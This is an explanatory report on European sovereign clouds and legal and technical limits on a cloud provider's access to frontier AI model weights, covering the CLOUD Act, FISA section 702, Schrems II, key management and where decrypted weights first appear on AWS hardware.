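# European sovereign clouds as precedents for keeping the cloud provider away from frontier model weights

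## Cloud providers and the trust boundary

A cloud provider rents out computers over a network. Customers pay for the processors, storage or finished software they use, but they do not own the machines or enter the buildings that house them. The largest providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. A sovereign cloud is a cloud service whose seller promises protection from access or interruption by foreign governments and, in some versions, by the foreign company that wrote the software. European governments want sovereign clouds so that they can use American technology without giving the American company, or the US government that can give it orders, access to their data.

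Developers of the most capable AI models have a similar problem, because their models' weights are usually stored on a cloud company's machines. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Whether the European arrangements could keep the cloud company away from the weights depends first on what a provider can access in an ordinary cloud.

### What each layer lets its administrator do

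*NIST Cloud Computing Reference Architecture* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2011), published by the US standards agency, divides a cloud into three layers. The bottom layer contains the buildings, power, cooling, servers, disks and network equipment. The middle layer contains the hypervisor, a program that splits one physical server into several virtual machines and keeps them apart. It also contains the software that allocates machines, controls access and monitors use, which engineers now call the control plane. The top layer contains the services that customers see. Each layer depends on the one beneath it.

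How much of the system the customer runs depends on the type of cloud service. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing on the EU bill of that name, lists three types: infrastructure (virtual machines on which customers install an operating system), platforms (tools for building and running applications) and finished applications. Companies that train large models generally rent infrastructure, which gives them the most control. Even then, the provider still controls the hardware, the hypervisor and the host operating system, as Liu and colleagues explain.

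The table shows who can read what passes through each layer of an ordinary cloud with no special protection, which may not be the party responsible for that layer.

| Layer | Usual administrator | What the administrator can see | What the administrator can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Provider or landlord | Equipment and cabling; the contents of any unencrypted disk | Power, cooling, network links, attached devices |
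| Hardware and firmware | Provider, using the makers' updates | Server consoles and faults; on some designs, memory | The code that runs before anything else starts |
| Hypervisor | Provider | The memory of every virtual machine on the server, including keys and decrypted files | Running machines: pause, copy or alter them |
| Control plane | Provider | Lists of machines, disks, users and permissions | Permissions; copies of disks; creation and deletion of machines |
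| Customer's software | Customer | Whatever the customer's programs handle | The same |

Large providers restrict these powers with access rules and logging, and some newer servers have no way for the provider's staff to log in. But the provider created those restrictions and can usually change them.

A protection at one layer can fail at a lower one. Disk encryption protects data on a stolen disk, but it doesn't protect a running model's weights from a hypervisor administrator, because the weights must be in memory and a processor can compute only on decrypted data (called "data in use"). Some customers rent whole servers without a hypervisor, which removes one row of the table but leaves the provider with the other three.

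### Why frontier weights sit on rented machines

Companies train large language models in the cloud mainly because of cost. According to the European Parliament briefing, training requires high-performance computing, which would be expensive for a company to build and maintain itself and would give it less flexibility than the cloud.

In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud, AWS, for up to five gigawatts of capacity. It was already using over one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. Amazon also sells access to Claude through its own service, Bedrock, so there must be working copies of the weights on machines that serve Amazon's customers as well as Anthropic's. OpenAI has a five-year, $300 billion contract with Oracle. Infobae's *Oracle asegura que tiene fondos para cumplir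 su contrato* (2026) reports that, according to Oracle, OpenAI trained an Astra model at Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI also plans to use two gigawatts of Trainium capacity at AWS (OpenAI, 2026).

These developers can't easily leave their cloud providers. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. A developer that comes to distrust its provider will therefore need a way to keep the provider away from its weights while still renting the provider's machines.

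### The trust boundary

The trust boundary encloses the people, companies and components that must behave correctly for a secret to stay secret. Any of them could leak it, through malice or by mistake. A party outside the boundary could not learn the secret even if it turned hostile.

If a developer stores encrypted weights on rented disks and leaves the key in the provider's key service, the technician who replaces a broken disk is outside the trust boundary, because a dishonest technician would get only encrypted data. The staff who run the key service are inside it, along with the hypervisor's administrators, the firmware's author and the developer's own engineers. Moving the key to a device in the developer's office removes the key-service staff from the boundary but not the hypervisor's administrators, because the rented server still has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Confidential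 computing is meant to remove those administrators too. Its hardware isolates data in use from the machine's administrator and proves to the customer which code is running, but the developer then has to trust the hardware's maker.

A contract does not move a provider outside the trust boundary. It can help by making misconduct expensive, but a provider that promised not to look would still be able to. The same is true of a company policy or a statement to parliament.

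The definition also covers only secrecy. A provider that can't read the weights can still switch off the machines that hold them, so a buyer that wants continuity needs a separate list of the parties it relies on to keep the service running.

### Five ways a provider can fail a customer

A cloud provider can disclose a customer's data without any wrongdoing by its staff, because a court or agency can legally order it to. Some orders also forbid the provider from telling the customer. An order is extraterritorial when the data are in another country but the provider is within the issuing state's jurisdiction.

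An employee can abuse access that the job requires. In 2010 Google dismissed David Barksdale, an engineer who had broken company rules by using his position to look into the accounts of teenagers he knew.

An intruder who takes over the provider's systems gains the powers of the people who run them. In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft linked to China obtained one of the company's signing keys, forged login tokens with it and read the email of senior US officials. Better passwords would not have protected those officials, because the failure was in systems that Microsoft ran.

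Cloud providers also have commercial interests of their own. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, published in October 2026, describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", Hindustan Times reports. They can see its pricing and commercial terms, and Amazon owns roughly 9% of the company. The filing also warns that they could favour their own models, including in access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. These warnings concern commerce rather than theft, and a provider has a strong financial reason to leave weights alone. The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI account for about half of the $2 trillion in orders held by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. A provider caught copying a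 customer's model would put its share of that money at risk. But this deterrent is weaker when copying is hard to detect, and a provider that copies memory from below the customer's software may leave no trace that the customer can see.

Finally, the provider can cut the service off, over a dispute or because a government forbids it to serve the customer. In May 2025 the press reported that Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft replied that it had never suspended its services to the court. European politicians have cited the case ever since.

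### What Europe set out to prevent

European policy on sovereign clouds developed mainly out of concern that a foreign government could legally order a provider to hand over data or make it cut off service. Sovereign clouds must also meet ordinary cybersecurity rules, which cover rogue employees and intruders, but those rules are not why sovereign clouds were created.

The usual name for this goal is "digital sovereignty", but the term covers much more and has no agreed meaning. *Digital sovereignty* (Burwell and Propp, 2026), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, distinguishes it from two related terms. Strategic autonomy comes from foreign and defence policy and means the capacity to play an independent geopolitical role. Technological sovereignty is closer to industrial policy. A European Parliament committee defined it in 2025 as an ability to build capacity, resilience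 and security by reducing dependence on foreign actors and single suppliers. Data sovereignty and cloud sovereignty are narrower terms for parts of digital sovereignty. The European Commission's research centre, cited in the European Parliament briefing, defines digital sovereignty as strategic independence in the digital domain "while remaining open and connected to global networks", and includes citizens' skills and competitive markets in it.

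Burwell and Propp list four unsettled questions. The first is whether the companies must be European or whether it is enough to favour European ones. The second is whether ownership matters, or effective control, or only the level of risk. The others are whether the rules should cover every sector and whether friendly countries can take part.

The loose use of "sovereign" matters to anyone with a secret to protect, because a cloud can be sovereign in one sense and not in another. A company with European owners, staff and data centres may do a lot for European industry and still install an American supplier's software updates every week. Customers can't tell from the word "sovereign" whether that supplier could read their data.

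In 2013 Edward Snowden disclosed how US intelligence agencies obtained data from American internet companies. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 confirmed that American providers must produce data they control even when it is stored abroad. In its Schrems II judgment of July 2020, the EU's highest court struck down the main legal basis for sending personal data to the United States. The first draft of EUCS, an EU-wide certification scheme for clouds, appeared later that year. In 2022 France added protection against non-European law to its own scheme, SecNumCloud. S3NS, a Thales company that runs Google's cloud software in France, obtained SecNumCloud qualification in December 2025, and Amazon opened its AWS European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA).

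### Which failures matter most for weights

The ranking is different for model weights. An order or a leak typically exposes only some of a ministry's records, whereas one complete copy of a model gives away nearly everything, and nobody can recall it afterwards. Even a model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up only two terabytes and fits on one disk.

Intruders and dishonest employees at the cloud provider are the first threats to guard against. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing names state-backed hackers and insiders as threats to Anthropic's proprietary data, including its models, and mentions people who might seek a job there under a false identity. The filing is concerned with Anthropic's own systems and staff, but an attacker who wants the weights has the same motive to try the provider, which has far more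 staff. The provider's own commercial interest is probably the next threat, because an AI developer competes with Amazon, unlike the typical European customer, which is a hospital or a ministry.

Legal orders are a weaker reason to lock out the cloud provider when the developer, provider and machines are all American, because the US government can serve its order on the developer directly. Locking out the provider would then mainly ensure that the developer learns of the order. Legal orders matter more when copies of the weights are held abroad. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon includes more capacity in Asia and Europe for running Claude, and a foreign government could pressure the local operator there, just as Europeans worry that the US government could pressure American providers.

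If a cloud provider cut off a developer, it would hurt the developer badly, since nobody can replace gigawatts of computing capacity in a week. A developer that keeps its own copy of the weights would lose time and revenue, but not the weights.

### Six questions to ask of any cloud

A cloud's trust boundary follows from the answers to six questions.

1. Whom can a government give orders to? The location of the servers settles only part of this, because a parent company or an employee abroad may also be within a court's reach.
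2. Who holds the keys? Encryption shuts out only those who can obtain neither the key nor the memory in which a machine uses it.
3. Who operates the cloud? The operator's staff run it day to day. They may work for a different company from the supplier, which writes and maintains the software; in an ordinary cloud the provider is both.
4. Who owns the operator? An owner can replace the managers who refused a request.
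5. Who supplies the updates and the hardware? A new version of the hypervisor or firmware can remove a restriction that the old version enforced. In Anthropic's case Amazon designs the Trainium chips as well as running the cloud around them.
6. Who checks? Liu and colleagues give this task to an independent auditor, who judges whether security controls are in place and work as intended. An auditor examines a sample over a certain period. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about its identity and the software loaded on it, can cover a particular machine at a particular moment, provided that the customer trusts whoever made the hardware.

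## Who can order a provider to hand over data

A government can force a company to hand over data if its courts or agencies have power over the company and the company can access the data. Where the data is stored matters much less, so checking a cloud for exposure to foreign orders starts with identifying the companies that own and run it.

### Tracing ownership and control

A hospital in Munich might rent machines in Frankfurt from the German subsidiary of an American provider. The subsidiary must obey German courts, but the parent, which must obey American courts, can instruct the subsidiary's managers. If support engineers in Ireland and India can log in to the machines, those two countries can also order the provider to hand over data.

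The hospital should also find out where every company that runs the machines, holds keys or writes the software is incorporated, who owns it, and where it has staff or substantial business. It then has to check whether each company can retrieve the data or instruct someone who can. French rules that cap foreign shareholdings in certain cloud providers are meant to reduce the number of governments that could demand the data.

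A European-owned provider can still receive orders from states outside Europe. In 2024 Canadian police served an order on the Canadian subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French provider, for customer records on servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud objected that French law forbade it to comply outside the treaty channels between France and Canada. An Ontario court upheld the order in September 2025, and the company challenged that ruling. Since August 2026 the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has similarly allowed authorities in one member state to order providers that serve EU customers to produce evidence for criminal cases, wherever the provider stores it.

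### The CLOUD Act test

The American rule grew out of a 2013 warrant that a New York magistrate issued for an email account in a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft stored the messages in Dublin and refused to produce them, arguing that a US warrant had no force in Ireland. An appeals court agreed in 2016. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act), which requires providers to produce data they control even when it is stored abroad.

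The Act amended the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law that criminal investigators use to obtain data from communications and cloud companies. A provider's duty to produce data covers whatever is in its "possession, custody, or control", including data stored abroad.

Control is the widest of those three terms. Some US courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the data, and others ask whether it has the practical ability. An American parent usually meets both tests for a subsidiary it owns outright. The answer is less clear when an independent European company runs American software under licence. The American supplier then has no right to the customer's data, but it may have the technical means to obtain it.

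The Act also applies to foreign providers within the jurisdiction of US courts, so a European cloud with a large American business can receive the same kind of order as Microsoft. Investigators still generally need a warrant to read the contents of files or messages, and a judge grants one only on probable cause that the account holds evidence of a crime. The US Justice Department said in 2019 that the Act gives investigators no new power to make a provider decrypt data.

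A provider can contest an order, but the special procedure in the Act is narrow. Within 14 days, the provider may ask the court to cancel or change a demand for contents if it reasonably believes both that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident and that complying would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. A government qualifies only if it has a data-access agreement with the United States and gives providers similar rights to object. Britain and Australia have such agreements. The EU began negotiating one in 2019 and still had none in 2025.

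For data in Germany or France, a provider would have to rely on comity, the older doctrine under which a US judge weighs American interests against those of the foreign state. If the judge decides that the American interest is stronger, the provider would face a conflict, because Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, does not recognize a foreign order for personal data unless an international agreement supports it or the GDPR allows the transfer on another ground. The provider would have to choose which law to break, and the customer would have no say.

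### Surveillance under section 702

The CLOUD Act concerns criminal evidence. Intelligence agencies use a different power, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), to obtain the communications of foreigners abroad. Under the procedure described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification with rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching what the agencies collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year. The government can then direct providers to assist, without a separate court order for each target.

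| | CLOUD Act | Section 702 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Criminal investigation | Foreign intelligence |
| Possible targets | Anyone, including Americans | Non-US persons believed to be abroad |
| What the court approves | A warrant for particular contents | A year's rules and procedures |
| Where the provider can object | The court that issued the order | The surveillance court |
| Whether the customer learns of it | Sometimes | Ordinarily not |

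Under section 702, the agencies select targets by details such as an email address or phone number. The US intelligence director's office estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article from the anoni.net community. In 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider to include many companies that merely have access to equipment that carries or stores communications. But section 702 doesn't cover data stored abroad as explicitly as the CLOUD Act does, and the Congressional Research Service describes it as a domestic surveillance power. It is therefore less certain how far section 702 compels an American company to retrieve files from Frankfurt.

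Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. It had been due to expire on 20 April, but Congress extended it by ten days, according to CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*. Congress then extended it by another 45 days after negotiations on reform failed, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026).

Collection has continued despite the lapse. Under the transition rules, existing orders and directives stay in force until they expire, and the court reportedly approved a one-year certification in March 2026. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) says that authority expires on 17 March 2027. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's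 *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a prompt renewal to keep internet companies from refusing to comply.

A provider that refused would have a weak case. According to the Congressional Research Service, the surveillance court ruled in 2008 that it could still enforce directives issued under an earlier surveillance law that had since expired. The service also notes that the court can now hold a disobedient provider in contempt. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on section 702, also argues that companies must keep complying.

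As of mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to attach a renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill. The main dispute is whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out that this requirement would not help European customers, because it would protect only Americans.

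If Congress lets the remaining authority expire, the government will generally need an individual FISA order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Far fewer people would be exposed, but providers would still receive secret orders.

### What Schrems II decided

The EU responded to these powers with rules on exporting personal data. Under the GDPR, a company may send personal data outside the EU if the European Commission has found that the destination protects it adequately. Without such a finding, the company can use other safeguards, most often standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms the Commission has approved in advance.

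The Court of Justice of the European Union (2020) ruled on both routes in case C-311/18, known as Schrems II. Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, had a contract with Facebook Ireland, which sent some or all of its European users' data to its American parent's servers. In June 2013 he asked the Irish data protection regulator to stop the transfers, arguing that US law and practice did not protect the data from surveillance. The regulator refused, partly because the Commission had found US protection adequate. The Court struck down that finding in 2015, in the first Schrems judgment.

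Facebook Ireland then explained that it relied largely on standard contractual clauses, and Schrems rewrote his complaint to challenge those transfers. The regulator provisionally agreed with him that the clauses could not fix the problem, since they gave people rights against the companies but did not bind the US government. It took the matter to the Irish High Court, which referred eleven questions to the EU Court of Justice. Meanwhile, the Commission had adopted a new adequacy finding, Privacy Shield, for American companies that certified their own compliance with a list of principles.

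The Irish court had described two surveillance programmes that relied on section 702. Under PRISM, internet companies had to give the National Security Agency (NSA) all communications to and from a chosen "selector", such as an email address. Under UPSTREAM, the companies that run the internet's main cables had to let the NSA copy and filter the traffic. Separately, under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence, the NSA could collect data travelling to the United States through undersea cables. This last method needs no order to a cloud provider, so checking who owns the provider will not show whether data is exposed to it.

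The Court of Justice of the European Union found two defects in US law. One was a lack of proportionality. EU law allows interference with privacy only as far as strictly necessary, and any law that permits it must itself define the limits. Section 702 set no such limits to protect foreigners. The surveillance court checked whether a programme aimed to gather foreign intelligence, but not whether the agencies had properly targeted each person. The executive order also allowed bulk collection of data in transit without review by any judge.

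The other defect was that Europeans could not enforce the presidential limits on surveillance against the US authorities in court. Privacy Shield offered them an ombudsperson instead, but the Secretary of State appointed that official, and nothing in the Commission's decision protected the ombudsperson from dismissal or gave them power to bind the intelligence services. The Court held that the ombudsperson was no substitute for an independent tribunal.

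It therefore struck down Privacy Shield. It upheld the standard contractual clauses, but required the exporter and the recipient to check before any transfer whether the law of the destination country lets the recipient comply with them. If it does not, the exporter must add protections that make up for this, or stop transferring data. If the exporter does neither, the regulator must step in. A recipient whose government forbids it to reveal a demand must still tell the exporter that it can no longer comply with the clauses. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, later set out which technical protections could suffice, chiefly encryption.

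### Data that never leave the EU

Schrems II concerns transfers of personal data from the EU to other countries. It does not prohibit a European hospital from using an American-owned cloud in Frankfurt, and the Court did not decide whether such a cloud is unlawful if US authorities can order its parent company to hand over data.

In March 2021 France's highest administrative court heard a challenge from several associations to the storage of vaccination bookings with a Luxembourg subsidiary of Amazon. The judge allowed the storage to continue because the provider had promised to contest improper demands for data and the data was encrypted with a key held by a third party in France. In January 2023 Germany's data protection authorities took the view that the risk alone of a parent company being ordered to hand over data does not amount to a transfer, but that customers must still consider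 this risk when judging whether a provider is reliable enough to handle personal data.

If the parent company obeys an order and sends the data to the US government, that disclosure is a transfer subject to the GDPR's rules. A European regulator may later fine the provider, but the customer's data will no longer be secret.

The Court reasoned that a contract binds only the parties that signed it, so a provider's promise to its customer cannot restrain a government that has power over the provider. That reasoning also applies to data that isn't personal. The rest of the ruling is narrower because the GDPR protects information about people. Schrems II does not give a company the right to an adequacy assessment for trade secrets it stores with a cloud provider.

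### The Data Privacy Framework and the Latombe case

The United States tried to fix both defects. eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* reports that Executive Order 14086 of October 2022 strengthened the privacy safeguards for signals intelligence, and that an Attorney General regulation created a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. The Commission accepted these changes and adopted a new adequacy decision, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023.

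Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the European Commission's decision approving the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. He argued that the US Data Protection Review Court was neither impartial nor independent, because it depended on the executive. The General Court dismissed his action on 3 September 2025. It found enough safeguards in how the review court works and how its judges are appointed and dismissed, according to Lewis Silkin's *Transatlantic trouble* (2025), a law firm's commentary. The General Court was also satisfied that the review court could review surveillance after the fact.

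The ruling is weaker support for the framework than it may appear. The law firm King & Spalding's *Framework Intact, For Now* (2025) notes that the General Court examined US law as it stood when the Commission took its decision. The court therefore did not take into account that in January 2025 President Trump removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US watchdog that helps supervise the new safeguards, and left it without a quorum. A president can also revoke an executive order. If the safeguards disappear, the Commission can suspend or repeal the framework, as heise's *Judgment* reports, but this would not happen automatically.

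Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice at the end of October 2025. The appeal did not suspend the framework, so companies could keep relying on it while the case was pending. The result matters less to a customer worried about secrecy, because an adequacy decision makes a transfer lawful in Europe but does not change the American company's ability to read the data or its duty to obey a valid order.

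### The Cologne opinion and the Senate testimony

Germany's interior ministry commissioned legal scholars at the University of Cologne to assess how far American powers extend to data in European data centres. Their opinion became public in late 2025 after a freedom of information request. The scholars concluded that the reach of these powers depends on who controls the data rather than where it is stored. On their reading, US authorities can use both the Stored Communications Act and section 702 to obtain data stored by a European subsidiary if its American parent has ultimate control. European companies that do enough business in the United States may also be subject to these powers.

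The opinion also warns that a provider might face penalties if it used encryption to lock itself out of its customers' data, because US procedural law can require a company to preserve evidence that may become relevant to a case. This is the most debatable part of the opinion. A duty to preserve data does not obviously include a duty to be able to read it, and the Justice Department's account of the CLOUD Act suggests otherwise. The finding about control is better supported because it follows closely from the wording of the statute.

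On 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, appeared before a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. Senators asked whether he could guarantee, under oath, that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. He answered that he could not guarantee it, but that it had never happened. He said Microsoft challenges demands it considers unfounded and tries to redirect the requesting authorities to the customer.

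His answer is good evidence about who can order a provider to hand over data, because he gave it under oath and against his employer's commercial interest. It doesn't show that any data was handed over.

### What a low count can show

The companies reply with their own statistics. AWS states that, since it began reporting the figure in 2020, no request has led it to disclose to the US government any content that businesses or governments store outside the United States. Microsoft's regular reports on law-enforcement demands separate business customers from consumers, and the company uses them to argue that governments seldom ask a cloud provider for a business customer's files.

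Such orders are probably rare, and the chance of a secret order to the provider is probably very small for an ordinary business that is not itself under suspicion. Since 2017 the Justice Department has advised prosecutors to seek a company's data from the company itself where practical, rather than from its cloud provider. The company can usually find and explain the documents a prosecutor wants more easily than a provider such as Amazon can.

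AWS's count of zero covers only disclosures to the US government of content stored outside the United States. It excludes copies stored on machines in the United States, disclosures to any other state on the customer's list, and records of who connected, when and from where.

US law lets companies publish the number of national-security demands they receive only in broad bands. Amazon's lowest band runs from 0 to 249, so a reader can't distinguish a half-year with no demands from one with 200.

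The period is also short. If disclosures occurred independently at an average rate of one every two years across the whole company, five years would produce 2.5 on average, and the chance of seeing none would be *e*<sup>−2.5</sup>, or about 8%. At a rate of one every five years, that chance would be 37%. Five years without a disclosure is therefore fairly strong evidence against the higher rate, but much weaker evidence against the lower one.

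Governments don't pick customers at random, so a foreign ministry or a company with an unusually valuable secret is a far more likely target than the average AWS customer. Either rate would be negligible if spread over all of AWS's customers, but the published totals don't show how much more likely these targets are. The low count reflects past demand, and a buyer of that kind should assume that the legal power will still be there when someone wants to use it.

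### Interruption at the International Criminal Court

None of these figures covers government attempts to stop a service rather than read its data. European politicians cite the case of Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against people at the court involved in its investigations of Americans and Israelis, and Khan was the first person listed. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

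Microsoft's denial concerned its services to the court as a whole. Its spokesman added that the company had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both accounts can be true, since the court kept its service while one official lost his. It is unclear from Microsoft's wording who decided to disconnect him or who disabled his account. The episode is therefore poor evidence that Microsoft shuts down whole institutions on Washington's orders, but better evidence that sanctions on one person can disrupt a European customer's work.

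Unlike a demand for data, sanctions prohibit Americans from providing services to a listed person, with criminal penalties for wilful breaches. The government doesn't need to serve a warrant on the provider, and no judge hears the provider's objections before the ban takes effect.

On 30 April 2025, two weeks before the story broke, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised that the company would fight in court any government order to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe. He also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if Microsoft lost. It is doubtful that this would have helped Khan, because the promise is aimed at a general shutdown, and sanctions on a single official are not an order to suspend operations in Europe. Later in 2025 the International Criminal Court confirmed that it would replace its Microsoft office software with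 openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company.

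## What encryption keeps from the provider

If a provider stores a customer's encrypted files and can't obtain the key, a legal order for those files produces only ciphertext, the scrambled output of encryption. An intruder or a dishonest employee also gets only ciphertext. This protection works while the files are in storage, but it is much harder to maintain when a computer has to use them, as it must for a model's weights to be useful.

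### Storage and processing in the EDPB's guidance

Schrems II left companies to work out which protections could make up for foreign surveillance law. In response, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published *Recommendations 01/2020* (2021), which includes seven worked examples, called use cases. The EDPB found an effective technical solution for five and none for the other two.

Use case 1 is a European company that keeps backups with a hosting provider outside the EU. The provider never needs to read them. The EDPB considers encryption effective here if six conditions hold:

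1. The company encrypts the data strongly before sending them, and verifies who is receiving them.
2. The algorithm is state of the art and can withstand the authorities of the receiving country, given their computing power.
3. The encryption is strong enough for the whole period in which the data must stay secret.
4. Well-maintained software without known vulnerabilities implements the algorithm correctly, and someone has verified this, for example by certification.
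5. The company manages the keys reliably, from generation to revocation.
6. Only the company controls the keys, or a body it trusts in the European Economic Area or in a country with equivalent protection.

The third condition exists because an agency can collect ciphertext and store it until it can decrypt it. Weights probably need to stay secret for less time than medical records, since newer models overtake them within a few years.

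In the EDPB's use case 6, a customer transfers data to a cloud provider or similar company that needs the data in the clear to do its task. The use case also assumes that the authorities of that company's country have powers that in practice exceed what is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The EDPB was "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure" for this case, though it did not rule out that later technology might solve the problem. Encrypting the data on the network and on disk does not help if the provider has the keys, and the EDPB warns that a provider's duties under section 702 may extend to handing them over.

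The EDPB did accept one way to compute on data without revealing it to any provider. In use case 5, the customer splits the data among companies in different countries so that no single part reveals anything, and the authorities of those countries must not be able to pool the parts. The companies may then use secure multi-party computation, in which each participant works on its own share and learns nothing about the others. This method is practical for modest calculations, but a large language model would require the participants to exchange enormous amounts of data for every answer, which is far too slow for a commercial service.

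The guidance governs exports of personal data, but its technical reasoning also applies to model weights because it depends only on who can obtain the key.

### How envelope encryption works

Cloud services usually encrypt with two keys, a method called envelope encryption. Write *W* for the file, *d* for a data key that protects only this file or disk, and *k* for a root key that stays in a separate key service. E(*key*, *x*) means *x* encrypted under that key. As AWS describes the method, it works like this:

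1. The service generates a random data key *d*.
2. It encrypts the file with the data key: *C* = E(*d*, *W*).
3. The key service encrypts the data key with the root key: *w* = E(*k*, *d*). Engineers call *w* the wrapped key.
4. The service stores *C* and *w* side by side and erases the unencrypted *d*.

To read the file, a program sends *w* to the key service, gets *d* back and decrypts *C*. The root key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them.

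The method is popular because the key service handles only a 32-byte data key, even when the file is two terabytes. A company can change its root key by re-encrypting the data key, without touching the file. But anyone who obtains the data key can decrypt that file from then on without the key service. Strict control over the root key therefore protects the weights only until the key service releases the data key.

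### Three ways to hold the root key

By default, the provider generates, stores and uses the root key. This requires no work from the customer and protects the data from anyone who steals the disks, but not from the provider.

With customer-managed keys, the root key stays in the provider's key service, but the customer decides who may use it, can disable it and can read a log of its use. The provider owns the hardware modules, and its software enforces the customer's rules. Some customers generate the key themselves and import it, which vendors call "bring your own key". This makes less difference than the name suggests, because the provider's modules decrypt the imported key to use it. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI says in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the customer must still trust the provider to use the key as instructed.

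External key management keeps the root key outside the provider's systems. According to AWS's *External key stores*, Amazon's key service first encrypts the data key with its own key material, then sends the result to a proxy program that the customer runs. The proxy passes it to the customer's key manager, which adds a second layer of encryption. Neither side can remove both layers alone. Google Cloud offers a similar two-layer service and never receives the external key.

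| | Provider-held keys | Customer-managed keys in the provider's service | External key management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can decrypt | Provider | Provider's key service, under the customer's rules | Provider and customer's key manager together |
| Who can refuse | Provider | Customer, through rules the provider enforces | Customer, on its own equipment |
| What is logged | Whatever the provider records | Each use of the key, in the provider's log | Each request, in the customer's own log as well |
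| What revocation can't undo | The customer has nothing to revoke | Data keys already released; copies already made | The same |

External keys reduce reliability. AWS says that for most customers the added risks to availability and speed outweigh the security benefit, and it recommends a network round trip of 35 milliseconds or less between its systems and the key manager. A customer that loses its external key loses the data. Even a customer that still has its key can't decrypt the data without AWS, because of the inner layer of encryption. A developer worried about a provider cutting it off would need another, separately encrypted copy of its weights.

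Google gives the customer finer control by attaching a reason code to each request to use a key. The customer can set a policy that refuses certain codes, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*. Google employees may need a key to resolve a support request, repair corrupted storage or investigate abuse. Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* also includes a code for legal requests, so a customer can set its key manager to refuse whenever Google gives that reason.

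That comes close to a veto over foreign orders, but the customer has to trust the code, since Google's systems generate it. Either Google's key service or the external key manager enforces the refusal, depending on the customer's service package, and only the external key manager is outside Google's control. Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications* explains that the audit log records the reason only after the operation is complete, so the log can't block a request. The veto also covers only the decryption of stored data for use, so it doesn't apply once the weights are loaded, because no one then needs to request the key.

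An arrangement like this can also fall short of the EDPB's use case 1, even though the root key is in Europe. If the storage service encrypts the file, the provider receives it unencrypted, and the data key exists unencrypted on the provider's hardware. To meet the EDPB's conditions, a developer has to encrypt the file on its own machines, upload only the encrypted version, and keep the root key out of the provider's reach. AWS supplies a software library for the encryption, which removes the data key from memory as soon as possible and stores only a wrapped copy with the file.

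### Following a weight file to the accelerator

Suppose a developer keeps a two-terabyte weight file on an encrypted AWS disk volume and uses an external key store. The developer wants to load the model onto accelerators, the specialised chips (usually GPUs) that run large models.

1. The encrypted file and the wrapped data key are in AWS's storage. AWS can't read the file without the developer's key manager.
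2. The developer attaches the volume to a rented server. AWS's key service sends the wrapped key to the developer's key manager, which removes the outer layer. AWS's key service removes the inner one, and AWS now has the data key in the clear.
3. AWS encrypts the data key again for one particular server and sends it there. The server's Nitro card, an AWS-designed board that handles disk traffic, decrypts it. According to AWS's *Putting the pieces together*, the card keeps the key only in volatile memory, for as long as the volume is attached.
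4. The developer's program asks for the file, and the card decrypts the data as they arrive from storage. **Plaintext weights first exist here**, on a component that AWS designed and controls, before any of the developer's software has touched them.
5. The weights pass into the server's main memory. On an ordinary virtual machine, an administrator of the hypervisor can read them there.
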